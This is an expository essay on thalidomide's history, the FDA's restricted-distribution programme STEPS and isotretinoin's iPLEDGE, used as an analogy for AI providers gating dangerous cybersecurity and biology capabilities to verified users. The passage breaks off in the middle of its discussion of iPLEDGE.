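# Thalidomide's return under restricted distribution and gated access to dangerous AI capabilities

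## Thalidomide's withdrawal, its two approvals and the question they raise for AI

Thalidomide, which companies sold as a sedative in the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children before its withdrawal began in November 1961. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve it at the time, but approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Under both approvals, Celgene, the manufacturer, could supply the drug only through prescribers and pharmacies registered in a safety programme, and only to registered patients who accepted rules meant to prevent exposure during pregnancy.

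Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have recently adopted a similar policy. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help people defend a computer network or break into it, and a model that answers expert questions about viruses can likewise be used to protect people or harm them. Several companies therefore sell their most dangerous capabilities, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, only to users they have verified. Thalidomide is an older and better documented case of selling a dangerous product this way. How strongly it supports the AI companies' policy depends on why the conditions were acceptable for thalidomide, and on whether those reasons hold for such a different product.

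### The sedative and its withdrawal

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide on 1 October 1957 under the name Contergan. German pharmacies at first sold it without a prescription for sleeplessness and anxiety, and many women took it for morning sickness because it also relieved nausea. German law did not yet require companies to test drugs for harm to a fetus, and scientists commonly assumed that a drug taken by the mother would not cross the placenta. Other firms sold thalidomide under licence, and it eventually reached 46 countries. The British distributor advertised that doctors could give it "with complete safety to pregnant women and nursing mothers".

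Thalidomide is a teratogen, a substance that causes malformations in a fetus. The sensitive period runs from about the 20th to the 36th day after fertilisation, and the drug harms whichever part of the embryo is then forming: the ears and face around day 22, the arms around day 24, and the legs a few days later. A single 50 mg dose can cause this damage. Many women do not yet know they are pregnant at this stage, as Woodcock (1998), then head of the FDA's drug centre, noted in *Supervisory Review of NDA 20-785*, which gave the agency's final reasons for approving thalidomide. Affected children had missing or very short limbs, malformed ears and eyes, and defects of the heart and gut. According to Celgene's *Proposed Changes to Approved Thalomid Package Insert*, about 40% died at or shortly after birth. The exact number of victims is unknown, but some estimates run to 20,000.

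In November 1961 the German physician Widukind Lenz presented evidence linking the malformations to thalidomide, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug that month under pressure from the press and the public. Other countries followed, but Canada did not ban it until March 1962.

The United States escaped most of the disaster, partly by luck. The American licensee applied for approval in September 1960, and Frances Oldham Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly sent the application back for lack of proper evidence. By Woodcock's account, the agency was worried about neuropathy, a kind of nerve damage that the drug also causes, and was still waiting for answers on that when reports of malformed children arrived from Europe. So the agency held back the drug over a different harm from the one that made it notorious. Thalidomide still reached some Americans because the licensee had already given large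 quantities to physicians for testing, and at least 17 children in the United States had malformations as a result. Congress responded in 1962 with a law requiring companies to prove that a drug works before they sell it, a standard that thalidomide itself had to meet 36 years later.

### Leprosy and the approval of 1998

Thalidomide came back into use by accident. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a physician in Israel, gave it to a leprosy patient who was critically ill with erythema nodosum leprosum (ENL), a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy that causes tender skin lesions, fever and often inflamed nerves, joints or eyes. The patient slept for hours and then got out of bed without help. Trials followed, and for more than 20 years the US Public Health Service gave thalidomide to ENL patients as an investigational drug at its leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana. The hospital had no steady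 supplier and often made up the doses itself from imported powder. In December 1996 Celgene applied to sell the drug commercially.

Most of the evidence was then at least 25 years old. The World Health Organization (WHO) had coordinated the largest controlled trial, published in 1971, at four centres around the world. The 92 men with ENL who enrolled were randomly assigned a seven-day course of thalidomide or aspirin, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Patients who had not markedly improved by the eighth day began another course, possibly of the other drug, up to a total of four. The trial yielded 214 courses. By day 8, the skin lesions had gone in about 75% of the thalidomide courses and 25% of the aspirin courses. Among patients who began with a temperature above 38.5 °C, 2 of 44 on thalidomide and 12 of 24 on aspirin were still above that on day 8.

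Woodcock found this "fairly convincing", with reservations. The aspirin dose was too low to count as a proper anti-inflammatory treatment, so the comparison was close to one with a placebo. The trial therefore showed that thalidomide works, but not whether it works better than a good alternative. The investigators had also not defined "improved" skin, so she relied on the count of patients whose lesions had disappeared.

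The second trial, published in 1969, took place in Caracas, Venezuela, and involved 52 patients with more persistent disease. All had been ill with ENL for over three months, most for over a year. They received 173 seven-day courses, and the assessors recorded improvement after 78 of 85 thalidomide courses (92%) and 24 of 88 placebo courses (27%). Complete remission, the strictest measure, followed 51% of thalidomide courses and 5% of placebo courses. Patients were worse after 20 of the placebo courses and none of the thalidomide courses.

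Thalidomide makes people sleepy, so the doctors who scored patients' skin could have guessed who was taking it. Woodcock answered this objection with a worst case. Patients reported dizziness or drowsiness 28 times, always on thalidomide. Even if every report came from a patient scored as improved, and bias produced every one of those scores, 50 good responses out of 85 would remain, or 59%, more than twice the placebo rate. The reply is persuasive, although it covers only the cases in which somebody recorded the side effect.

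A smaller pair of trials in Malaysia, published in 1971, tested whether thalidomide could replace the steroids on which people with severe ENL depended. In the first, seven of nine patients cut their steroid dose by between 61% and 100% within four weeks, and those who then stopped thalidomide gradually went back towards their old doses. This was important because the alternatives were poor. Long-term steroids do serious harm. Clofazimine, the other drug the FDA had approved for ENL, turns lighter skin red, which many patients could not bear (physicians had reported suicides), and it can cause fatal inflammation of the bowel.

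None of the short trials could show whether thalidomide protects nerves or eyes, so the FDA approved it only for the skin lesions. In September 1997, the agency's outside advisers had voted 6 to 1 that the drug was effective against the lesions. When the FDA announced the approval in July 1998, it said the advisers had recommended it (FDA, 1998), but the vote Woodcock recorded was only on effectiveness, not on whether a known teratogen should be sold.

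Woodcock estimated that the United States had about 100 new ENL cases a year. Companies usually test a new drug on a few thousand people and then sell it to a hundred or a thousand times as many, so rare side effects come to light only after approval. But far more people had already taken thalidomide than would need it for ENL in the United States, and its dangers were well known. It was still uncertain whether doctors, pharmacists and patients could prevent its use during pregnancy. In Brazil, where doctors had used thalidomide for severe ENL since 1965, for most of that time without strict controls, researchers had recorded at least 33 affected births by 1996.

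### Myeloma and the approval of 2006

Once a drug is on the American market, doctors may lawfully prescribe it for diseases the FDA has not approved it to treat, which is called off-label use. Woodcock expected some off-label use of thalidomide, and thought the burden of the restrictions would confine it to very serious illnesses without a satisfactory alternative. None of the restrictions she listed required the patient to have leprosy.

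Interest in thalidomide for myeloma was already growing. In 1994 Robert D'Amato, working in the cancer researcher Judah Folkman's laboratory, had found that the drug blocks the growth of new blood vessels, which tumours need. Some time later the wife of a man dying of myeloma telephoned Folkman, who persuaded the man's doctor to try thalidomide. This led to a trial at the University of Arkansas, published in 1999. All 84 patients had myeloma that had resisted earlier treatment, which for 76 of them included high-dose chemotherapy. They all received thalidomide, starting at 200 mg a day and rising to as much as 800 mg. The investigators judged response by the level of the abnormal protein that myeloma cells release into blood and urine. It fell by at least a quarter in 27 patients (32%) and by at least half in 21 (25%), which is why later papers cite both percentages for the same trial. Two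 patients had a complete remission.

The trial had no comparison group. According to Farrell's *FDA Approvals in Multiple Myeloma*, a set of slides from the agency's cancer-drug office, the FDA attributes tumour shrinkage to the treatment, so a response rate is informative even without a control group. How long patients live or stay free of progression also depends on how fast the disease would have progressed anyway, and a single-group trial cannot separate that from the drug's effect. The 58% one-year survival rate among the Arkansas patients is therefore hard to interpret.

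Doctors prescribed thalidomide for myeloma without waiting for better evidence. The 2005 review *The current status of thalidomide in the management of multiple myeloma* estimated that more than 50,000 myeloma patients had taken the drug, and reported a response rate of about 30% in patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. Yet in 2004 the FDA had told Celgene that its application to sell thalidomide as a single-drug treatment for myeloma was not approvable.

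The trial that changed the agency's position was reported in *Phase III Clinical Trial of Thalidomide Plus Dexamethasone Compared With Dexamethasone Alone* (Rajkumar, Blood and colleagues, 2006). It randomly assigned 207 previously untreated patients to dexamethasone, a steroid that was already a standard treatment, or to dexamethasone with 200 mg of thalidomide a day. Patients and doctors knew who received what. A response required the abnormal protein to fall by at least half (by more than 90% if it was measurable only in urine), confirmed by a second measurement at least two weeks later. Within four months, 62 of 99 eligible patients on the combination had responded (63%), compared with 41 of 100 on dexamethasone alone.

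Celgene's package insert gives lower figures for the same trial, 51.5% and 35.6%. The insert includes all 207 patients, while the journal article excludes eight who turned out to be ineligible. That explains only part of the gap, because 51.5% of 103 patients is 53 responders, nine fewer than in the article. The combination's advantage is 16 percentage points in the insert, compared with 22 in the article.

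Patients on the combination also had more side effects. According to Celgene, 22.5% of them had a blood clot in a vein or in the lungs, compared with 4.9% of those on dexamethasone alone. Rajkumar and colleagues had specified a set of severe toxic effects in advance, and 45% of patients on the combination had at least one, compared with 21% in the other group. They had not designed the trial to detect a difference in survival.

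On this evidence the FDA granted accelerated approval in May 2006. This provisional approval for serious diseases rests on a surrogate end point, here the protein level, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and the company must confirm that benefit afterwards. In its press release, *Thalomid(R) sNDA Granted FDA Approval For Treatment Of Newly Diagnosed Multiple Myeloma* (2006), Celgene acknowledged that no controlled trial had yet shown a real benefit, such as longer survival. Stronger evidence came two years later, when *Multicenter, Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Study of Thalidomide Plus Dexamethasone Compared With Dexamethasone* (Rajkumar, Rosiñol and colleagues, 2008) repeated the comparison in 470 patients, this time with a placebo. HealthDay reported that 63% of patients responded on the combination and 46% without thalidomide, and that the median time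 until the disease progressed was 22.6 months with thalidomide and 6.5 months without it.

The second approval, for myeloma, opened the drug to many more patients. Celgene estimated about 14,600 new cases of myeloma a year, well over a hundred times the estimate for ENL. But the median age in the 2006 trial was 65 and the youngest patients were in their late thirties, so a count of users would greatly overstate the number who could become pregnant.

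### Selling under conditions, in medicine and in AI

The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 under restricted distribution, which means that a drug is sold only through registered parties who meet set conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Approval with restrictions to assure safe use* lets the FDA approve an effective drug that is safe only if its distribution or use is restricted. The agency may limit the drug to certain facilities or specially trained physicians, or require a medical procedure such as a test before its release. The limits must be proportionate to the particular danger. Thalidomide was the first drug for which the FDA used this rule, and Celgene set up the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (STEPS) to satisfy it.

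In 2007 Congress gave the FDA a general power to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that goes beyond a drug's ordinary label. Under the US Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (2016), the FDA can require one from a manufacturer when it is "necessary to ensure that the benefits of the drug outweigh the risks". Some of these programmes consist only of letters and leaflets, and others restrict distribution as STEPS did. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an FDA perspective written for physicians, says they exist to let patients get drugs "with risks that would otherwise exceed their benefits". This means that the same capsule can be too dangerous to sell without such a programme and acceptable with one.

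For both drugs and AI, the gate is the point at which a supplier checks that a safe-use condition has been met before releasing the product. For a woman who could become pregnant, the main safe-use condition for thalidomide is a negative pregnancy test. A breach is any use that violates the condition, whether through error, deceit or theft. Diversion is a breach in which an authorised user passes the product to somebody unauthorised, as when a patient shares capsules with a friend.

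An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training it on data. Companies release models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers and users send it requests over the internet, so the provider can refuse a request, record it or close the account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately and alter it. Thalidomide in a registered pharmacy resembles a hosted model in that somebody stands between the product and the user. The resemblance weakens once the patient takes the drug home, because the pharmacist no longer sees what happens to the capsules.

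AI providers use safeguards to block harmful requests. They train the model to refuse such requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts. These safeguards can also block legitimate work, because a security engineer testing her employer's network may ask the same question as an attacker. Gated access addresses this problem by giving a capability only to users the provider has verified. For instance, a provider might relax some safeguards for a hospital's security team while keeping them in place for everyone else.

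### The argument for sale under conditions

The reasoning behind the thalidomide approval applies, if it is sound, to any dangerous product that does some people a great deal of good. It has five premises:

1. The benefit of the product justifies the residual risk, which is the risk that remains when the conditions are in force.
2. The supplier controls supply, so that people can get the product only through the gate.
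3. Whoever stands at the gate can check the safe-use condition.
4. The supplier or a regulator finds breaches and answers them.
5. The burdens of the conditions fall fairly, and whoever holds the power to exclude users holds it fairly.

The conclusion is only that sale under these conditions is permissible. It doesn't follow that the company ought to sell, or that these conditions are the best ones. If a premise is false, the sale could still be permissible, but a defender would need another argument for it.

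The claim about benefit depends on the three that follow it. Residual risk is roughly the number of users, times the chance that a given user commits a breach, times the harm that one breach does. Control of supply, a reliable check and a quick response all reduce the chance of a breach. The ENL and myeloma figures show why the three factors need separate attention. Thalidomide's potential users multiplied between the two approvals, while the chance of a pregnancy per user almost certainly fell because the new users were older. The harm per breach barely changed, since a breach that exposes one pregnancy harms one family. That harm is much less clear for a capability that could help someone shut down a hospital's computers or spread a disease.

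Control of thalidomide's supply was never perfect. The American births of children harmed by the drug in the early 1960s resulted from test samples that the company itself had given out before anyone had restricted access. After 1998 it was easier to argue that supply was controlled, because Celgene had the only approved product and knew which pharmacies held it. A maker of hosted models can say something similar about its own model, but users could avoid its restrictions by switching to a rival's open-weight model of equal ability.

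Checking the condition was also fairly straightforward for thalidomide, at least when the drug was dispensed. A laboratory can test for pregnancy, and the patient normally has as much reason as anyone to want a true result. An AI provider, by contrast, wants to know what a customer intends to do, which is harder to check.

Woodcock committed the FDA in advance to treating any verified fetal exposure, meaning a pregnancy during which the woman takes or has just taken the drug, as a failure of the system that called for further action. The agency could withdraw the approval if the restrictions proved inadequate. That threat is effective only if exposures are detected, and a pregnancy is difficult to hide from a programme that keeps testing for it.

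Fairness is the easiest of the five to overlook, because the conditions burden one group to protect another. A woman with ENL or myeloma takes the tests and answers the surveys to protect a child she may not intend to conceive. Woodcock's standard was that patients should get the drug "without extraordinary burdens", and Congress later wrote a similar one into law. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, says that the FDA must therefore ask outside advisers about one of the stricter programmes at least once a year, including whether it is "not unduly burdensome on patient access". The fairness premise also covers the power to exclude people. Celgene controlled access to thalidomide and profited from every capsule sold, but it did so under rules that a public agency had reviewed and could change.

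## The STEPS programme: how thalidomide was sold under conditions

From 1998, Celgene sold thalidomide in the United States only through STEPS. Unlike the usual controls on medicines, the programme required evidence about the individual patient before she could have the capsules.

### Restricted distribution and the other ways to control a drug

With a warning label, the manufacturer tells doctors and patients about a danger and leaves the decision to them. If a doctor overlooks the warning, the pharmacist will normally still fill the prescription. Requiring a prescription adds a trained person's judgement, but nobody has to record whether that person considered pregnancy, and nobody keeps a list of the people who took the drug.

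The schedules for controlled drugs are stricter. An American doctor who prescribes morphine needs a federal registration, and the pharmacy has to account for its stock. The purpose is to prevent addiction and trafficking, so the checks cover who handles the drug and in what quantities. The pharmacist doesn't have to confirm a medical fact about the patient. Brazil's approach to thalidomide was closer to this model. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, a 1998 decree placed the drug among the substances under special control.

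A ban would have ended all legal supply of thalidomide, including to men and to women who could not become pregnant. These two groups made up about 95% of its American users by the end of 2004.

Under restricted distribution, a drug stays on sale, but each release requires a documented act. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* calls such schemes "performance-linked" and lists thalidomide and clozapine among the handful of drugs that had them. Clozapine treats schizophrenia but can destroy a patient's white blood cells, so pharmacies dispensed it only with a recent blood test result. Celgene based STEPS partly on experience with clozapine and the acne drug isotretinoin.

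### One patient's route through the programme

In about 2003, a doctor who wanted to give thalidomide to a 35-year-old American woman had to be on Celgene's register of prescribers already. When the programme was new, doctors joined the register by agreeing to follow its rules on which patients were eligible and how to monitor them (Zeldis, Williams and colleagues, 1999). Celgene planned to admit only 500 physicians and 500 pharmacies in the first three months, according to *Celgene Thalomid Initial Availability Will Be Limited to 500 Physicians* in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet.

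The doctor then had to decide whether the patient could become pregnant. Under the prescribing information of the time, Celgene's *Thalomid (thalidomide) Capsules*, every sexually mature woman counted as able to become pregnant unless she had had a hysterectomy or had gone 24 months in a row without a period after menopause. A history of infertility did not exempt her. A woman in this group could have thalidomide only if other treatments were inappropriate and the doctor judged that she understood the instructions and could reliably carry them out.

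The patient next hears the risks from her doctor, reads about them and watches a videotape. She signs a consent form acknowledging the risks, and agrees to join the patient registry, not to share her capsules and not to give blood. If she is aged 12 to 18, a parent or guardian must also read the material and agree to ensure that she complies.

She can't start treatment until she has used two methods of contraception at the same time for four weeks. One has to be highly effective, such as an intrauterine device, hormonal contraception, sterilisation or a partner's vasectomy. The other can be a latex condom, a diaphragm or a cervical cap. The only alternative is to abstain continuously from sex with men. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Thalidomide* added that some medicines weaken the contraceptive pill, and that women who took them had to use two barrier methods instead. One of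 those medicines is rifampin, a standard treatment for leprosy, so the problem was likely to arise among the patients for whom the agency had approved thalidomide.

Within the 24 hours before treatment begins, the patient has a pregnancy test that can detect the pregnancy hormone at 50 thousandths of a unit per millilitre. The doctor must have a written report of a negative result before writing the prescription. She takes the prescription to a pharmacy that has also registered with Celgene, where the pharmacist checks that she is enrolled in the programme and dispenses no more than 28 days' supply.

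She then has a pregnancy test every week for the first four weeks. After that she has one every four weeks if her periods are regular and every two weeks if they aren't, plus an extra test if she misses a period or bleeds abnormally. She regularly completes a confidential survey about her contraception, tests and use of the drug. When the capsules run out, she needs another test and a new prescription to get more. If she becomes pregnant, she must stop the drug at once, and her doctor must report the case to the FDA and Celgene and refer her to an obstetrician who knows about drugs that harm a fetus. When treatment ends, she returns any leftover capsules to the pharmacy and keeps using both contraceptive methods for another four weeks.

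Somebody could check the paperwork for the three registrations, the negative pregnancy test and the quantity supplied. But nobody could see whether a patient used both methods of contraception or shared her capsules, so those conditions depended on her word.

The timing of the tests shows how much depended on the patient's word. A test of the required sensitivity usually turns positive about two weeks after fertilisation, and the sensitive period for malformations runs from about day 20 to day 36. A test could therefore miss a 13-day-old pregnancy. With weekly testing, the next test would detect it on day 20, as the sensitive period begins. With testing every two weeks, the next test would fall on day 27, when the most sensitive days for the ears have passed and those for the limbs are under way. With testing every four weeks, it would fall on day 41, after the whole period had passed. The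 extra test after a missed period narrows the gap, but only if the patient notices and reports it. The test before treatment was therefore good at keeping thalidomide from women who were already detectably pregnant, and later tests could cut an exposure short. Preventing pregnancy during treatment depended on contraception, which the pharmacist could not verify.

### The rules for men

Male patients also had to register, accept the warnings in writing and complete the survey, but they did not have to pass a test. During treatment and for four weeks after his last dose, a man had to wear a latex condom whenever he had sex with a woman who could become pregnant, even if he had had a vasectomy. He could not donate sperm.

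When the FDA announced the approval, nobody knew whether thalidomide got into semen. By the time of the prescribing information described above, a study had detected it in the semen of HIV-positive men taking 100 mg a day, but the risk to a fetus was still unknown. The condom rule, which applied to more than half of all patients, therefore began as a precaution and remained one. Woodcock explained that the man's partner could be pregnant.

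### Layers of protection

Woodcock's 1998 review set out several layers of checks, so no single one had to work every time. The outermost layer limited prescribing and dispensing. She thought these limits would deter doctors from prescribing the drug without careful consideration, but that determined patients and doctors could still get past them.

A registry of every patient supported those limits and made it possible to follow up with each one. For an ordinary drug, the FDA receives scattered reports of harm and has to guess how many people took the drug. With a complete registry, it could count both the exposures and the users and calculate a rate. The registry also made it possible to ask patients what they did between doctor's visits.

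Woodcock promised that the FDA would also inspect the various parts of the programme within its first three months of operation and periodically after that. The agency formed a team to investigate any report of a suspected exposure quickly. It told the public that it would re-evaluate the entire distribution system if even one fetal exposure occurred. As a last resort, it could withdraw the approval.

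These layers were less independent than they look. The registry would record a hidden pregnancy only if the patient, her doctor or a test revealed it, and pharmacy inspectors saw dispensing records, not what patients did at home. A woman who neglected contraception but said on the survey that she had used it would have passed the prescriber's checks, the registry and the inspection, at least until her next pregnancy test.

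### The record to the end of 2004

The main evidence on how STEPS performed comes from *Thalidomide use in the US* (2006), a retrospective review of the programme's patients from September 1998 to 31 December 2004. About 124,000 patients had registered by then, 43% of them female. About 6,000 were women who could become pregnant, or 5% of all patients and 11% of the women.

In that group, 72 women tested positive for pregnancy, but 69 of the results were false. One of the other three was pregnant while taking thalidomide. She received the drug after her first test was negative, stopped when a later test was positive, and miscarried. The other two were pregnant before they received thalidomide. The wording suggests that the test caught them in time, which would make them the clearest cases in which the gate kept the drug away from a pregnancy.

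A false-positive share of 96% is to be expected when real pregnancies are rare. If each of the 6,000 women had only the five or so tests required up to the end of the first month, laboratories ran about 30,000 tests, and 69 false positives would be a rate of roughly 0.2%. The false positives mattered to the women, though, who had to find out whether they were pregnant while a serious illness still needed treatment. *Thalidomide use in the US* advised doctors to expect false positives for that reason.

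One known exposure among about 6,000 fertile women is a good result, particularly for a drug that had harmed thousands of children. But it failed to meet the FDA's own standard, a "zero tolerance policy" for exposure during pregnancy, which the agency described in a newsletter for its drug-centre staff (FDA, 1998).

Slone Epidemiology Center's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program* summarises the two surveys that gathered evidence from patients themselves. The Center, at Boston University, ran the first from October 1998 to July 2001. Every patient had to fill in a questionnaire with the first prescription and another at later visits. The survey enrolled 26,655 people, of whom 6% were women who could become pregnant, and none reported a pregnancy. When a patient's answers revealed a serious lapse, the Center contacted her or her doctor. This was sensible, but it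 made the survey one of the programme's safeguards as well as a measure of its success.

In 2001 Celgene modified STEPS, and the Center's survey became voluntary. Every two to four months, patients who joined answered a questionnaire designed for their pregnancy risk. The Center had enrolled 34,815 people by 2004, about 47% of those it had contacted. About 3% were women who could become pregnant, and again none reported a pregnancy.

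Both surveys relied on self-report, and patients who had broken the rules had a reason to hide it, even in a confidential survey. The patients most likely to ignore the rules may also have been the least likely to enrol in the voluntary survey. Fertile women made up 3% of its participants, compared with 5% of all STEPS patients, which suggests such a bias, although a shift towards older cancer patients could explain part of the difference. To check how representative the volunteers were, the Center compared them with the patients who had declined, using information that Celgene had collected.

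The two surveys covered at most about 2,600 fertile women, and fewer if some took part in both. With no pregnancies reported among 2,600 women, the usual statistical rule of thumb is that the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 900, which would mean up to seven pregnancies among all 6,000 fertile women in STEPS. The programme's own records for much the same years include a pregnancy on thalidomide that no participant in either survey reported, which is direct evidence that the surveys could miss one. The woman may not have enrolled in either survey, but in that case the absence of reports is little evidence about the women who stayed out.

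The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness. *Thalidomide use in the US* concluded that STEPS was "critical" to managing the risk, but nobody observed similar patients taking thalidomide without the programme. Most users were seriously ill, many of the women of childbearing potential were probably close to menopause, and thalidomide's history was frightening enough to make any informed patient careful. Some women would have avoided pregnancy with only a warning. The data are strong evidence that few exposures occurred under STEPS, but much weaker evidence of how many the rules prevented.

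The knowledge questions better show what the education achieved. Women who could become pregnant knew more about the drug's risks than any other group. Knowledge of the STEPS rules varied with age, education and first language, and was generally highest between the ages of 30 and 79, a range that excludes patients in their twenties, who are the most fertile.

### Cancer patients under a leprosy approval

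The number of patients also shows how far thalidomide had moved beyond its approved use, ENL. Woodcock had estimated about 100 new ENL cases a year, or roughly 600 over the period of the review, but STEPS registered about 200 times as many people. Between 30 July 2001 and the end of 2004, over 88% of thalidomide use was for cancer. If Woodcock's estimate was anywhere near right, most of the remaining 12% or so must have been for diseases other than ENL.

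Throughout that period, ENL was the only use the FDA had approved. According to Pink Sheet's *Thalomid myeloma sNDA “approvable”*, Celgene applied in December 2003 to add myeloma. In October 2004 the FDA called the application approvable, meaning the company still had to satisfy further requests, and it did not give final approval until 2006.

None of this broke the programme's rules. A registered doctor could prescribe thalidomide for any disease, and the safe-use condition was the same for a 35-year-old with myeloma as for one with leprosy. This makes sense if the aim is to protect a fetus, because the drug does the same damage whatever illness the mother has. The programme had data on what patients were taking the drug for, without which nobody could have calculated the 88%, but it did not use that data to refuse anyone.

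The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 after weighing its benefits against its risks only for ENL. The great majority of users relied on their doctors to judge the benefit, at a time when the evidence in myeloma came mostly from trials without control groups. Those doctors turned out to be largely right, since randomised trials in 2006 and 2008 confirmed that the drug helps against myeloma. STEPS had nothing to do with that success, and would have supplied the same patients just as carefully if thalidomide had been useless against cancer.

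The access conditions did not protect patients from nerve damage or blood clots either, because a negative pregnancy test has no bearing on those risks. The FDA now requires a prominent warning about clots on the label, next to the one about birth defects.

Today insurers do some of the checking that STEPS left out. FEP Blue's *Thalomid*, an April 2026 coverage policy from a health plan for US federal employees, lists the diseases for which the plan will pay, including several for which the FDA has not approved the drug, such as Kaposi sarcoma and Castleman disease. The plan also requires both patient and prescriber to be enrolled in the safety programme. If the insurer refuses, a patient with enough money can still pay for the capsules herself.

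### The programme today

STEPS still exists under another name. An FDA document from about 2013 keeps the old title but abbreviates it as "Thalomid REMS", and the label now uses only the new name. Bristol-Myers Squibb, which bought Celgene in 2019, holds the approval. Doctors and pharmacies are now "certified" instead of registered, and "females of reproductive potential" has replaced the older phrase about childbearing.

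The rules have changed little. A woman who could become pregnant still needs two contraceptive methods from four weeks before treatment to four weeks after it, including any breaks in treatment. She now needs two negative pregnancy tests before she starts, up from one in the earlier prescribing information. Women who have had both ovaries removed are now exempt, and women past menopause are now exempt only if it occurred naturally, not if cancer treatment stopped their periods.

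Women also still complete the survey every month before the doctor can write a prescription, according to *Thalidomide—Then and Now*. Under Celgene's *Thalomid (thalidomide) Patient Physician Agreement Form* (2013), a patient agreed to return unused capsules at the company's expense and without a refund, and allowed her doctors and pharmacies to share her medical information. An order form from Accredo, a specialty pharmacy, allows no refills and has a space for an authorisation number and boxes that classify the patient by sex, age group and ability to become pregnant.

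The larger change is that the programme no longer covers all the thalidomide on the American market. In April 2023 the FDA approved one strength of a generic version from the Indian company Natco, with a separate programme called the "Thalidomide REMS". On 24 April 2026 it approved the other three strengths under that programme, which other generic makers must also be able to join. Three days later it approved changes to the programme for lenalidomide, and it did the same for pomalidomide, both close relatives of thalidomide that also treat myeloma. The changes clarified the audit rules and made pharmacists' training uniform across the programmes for the three brand-name drugs.

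The 2023 approval requires the makers of generic thalidomide to report to the agency every year how many prescriptions pharmacies dispensed without a confirmation number, for more than 28 days, or to patients who were not enrolled. They must also report how many doctors and pharmacies lost their certification, and why. For each pregnancy, they must report the contraceptive methods the patient used, the outcome and an analysis of the cause.

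## Isotretinoin and iPLEDGE: what gets through when the users are many and young

Only about 6,000 women who could become pregnant took thalidomide in the first six years of STEPS. Far more patients who could become pregnant take isotretinoin, an acne drug first sold as Accutane. According to the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, American pharmacies filled about 2 million prescriptions for the drug in 2022. Half were for women and girls, and 95% of those went to patients aged 12 to 45.

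Isotretinoin is also a potent teratogen. Brzeziński, Feszak and colleagues (2025), in *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment*, estimate that 20% to 35% of exposed fetuses develop major birth defects, and that many others have learning difficulties without visible malformation. The drug clears severe acne that other treatments have not, usually in one course of 15 to 20 weeks, so the people who want it are mostly young and otherwise healthy.

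### From a warning label to a database

Roche, the manufacturer, expected from animal studies that isotretinoin would harm a fetus. It put the drug on sale in September 1982 with a warning in the package insert and a brochure telling patients to avoid pregnancy. By October 1983 it had received seven reports of malformations. Roche set the warning in bold type, wrote to doctors and sent pharmacists red stickers for the bottles. More reports came in, and in 1988 the FDA called for a stronger programme.

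Under the Pregnancy Prevention Program of 1988, doctors were supposed to obtain a signed consent form, a pregnancy test and a choice of two contraceptives before prescribing. The package insert listed these steps as requirements, but nobody checked that doctors followed them. Roche then sponsored an evaluation among patients who volunteered. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* reports that 99% of the women remembered being told to avoid pregnancy, yet 36% had started treatment without a pregnancy test. There were 3.4 pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment, and a later study found 2.8. Almost all the women had already received the warning, so strengthening it was unlikely to help much.

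In September 2000 the FDA's advisers recommended registering every patient and prescriber and linking each prescription to a pregnancy test. Roche's next programme, the System to Manage Accutane-Related Teratogenicity (SMART), stopped short of that. From October 2001, doctors had to put a yellow sticker on each prescription to certify that a woman had had two negative pregnancy tests and chosen two contraceptives, and pharmacists were to fill only prescriptions that carried one. Pharmacists had no way of knowing whether the tests had been done. In an evaluation of the programme, 92% of women recalled the sticker, but 34% of those who could become pregnant hadn't had both tests, and 54% of those who were sexually active weren't using two contraceptives. The pregnancy rate changed little.

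The advisers met again in February 2004 and asked for compulsory registration and strict testing. The result was iPLEDGE, a single program shared by all the manufacturers, which became mandatory on 1 March 2006. It replaced the sticker with an authorisation number that the pharmacist must get from a central database.

### The monthly cycle

For a 22-year-old woman starting isotretinoin in 2019, a certified doctor first enrolled her and gave her a pregnancy test. She then used two contraceptives for 30 days, or committed to abstinence, and had a second test at a certified laboratory during the first five days of her period. She had seven days from giving that sample to collect the capsules.

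Within those seven days, the doctor had to log in to iPLEDGE and enter the negative result, the two contraceptive methods and a confirmation that he had counselled her. She had to log in separately, answer questions about the drug's risks and enter her own two methods. If her main method differed from the one the doctor had entered, the pharmacist could not get a number until they resolved the difference. Once the pharmacist had the number, he could dispense at most 30 days' supply, with no refills, and she had to repeat the process the next month. She was also supposed to have a pregnancy test after her last dose and another 30 days later, although in 2021 about 80% of patients who finished treatment skipped those tests.

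A woman who missed her first seven-day window to collect the drug had to wait at least 19 days after her last test before taking another, so that the new test could detect a pregnancy too recent for the last one. Men, and women who couldn't become pregnant, had 30 days to collect the drug and no questions to answer, but their doctors still had to record counselling every month.

### What the gate stops and what it misses

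Pharmacists rarely dispense isotretinoin without authorisation. They did so at most twice per 10,000 authorised prescriptions between March 2017 and December 2021. The second pregnancy test also prevents some fetal exposures. IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), written by the manufacturers' joint group, reports at least 516 women between 2006 and 2021 whose pregnancies were discovered before they received any capsules.

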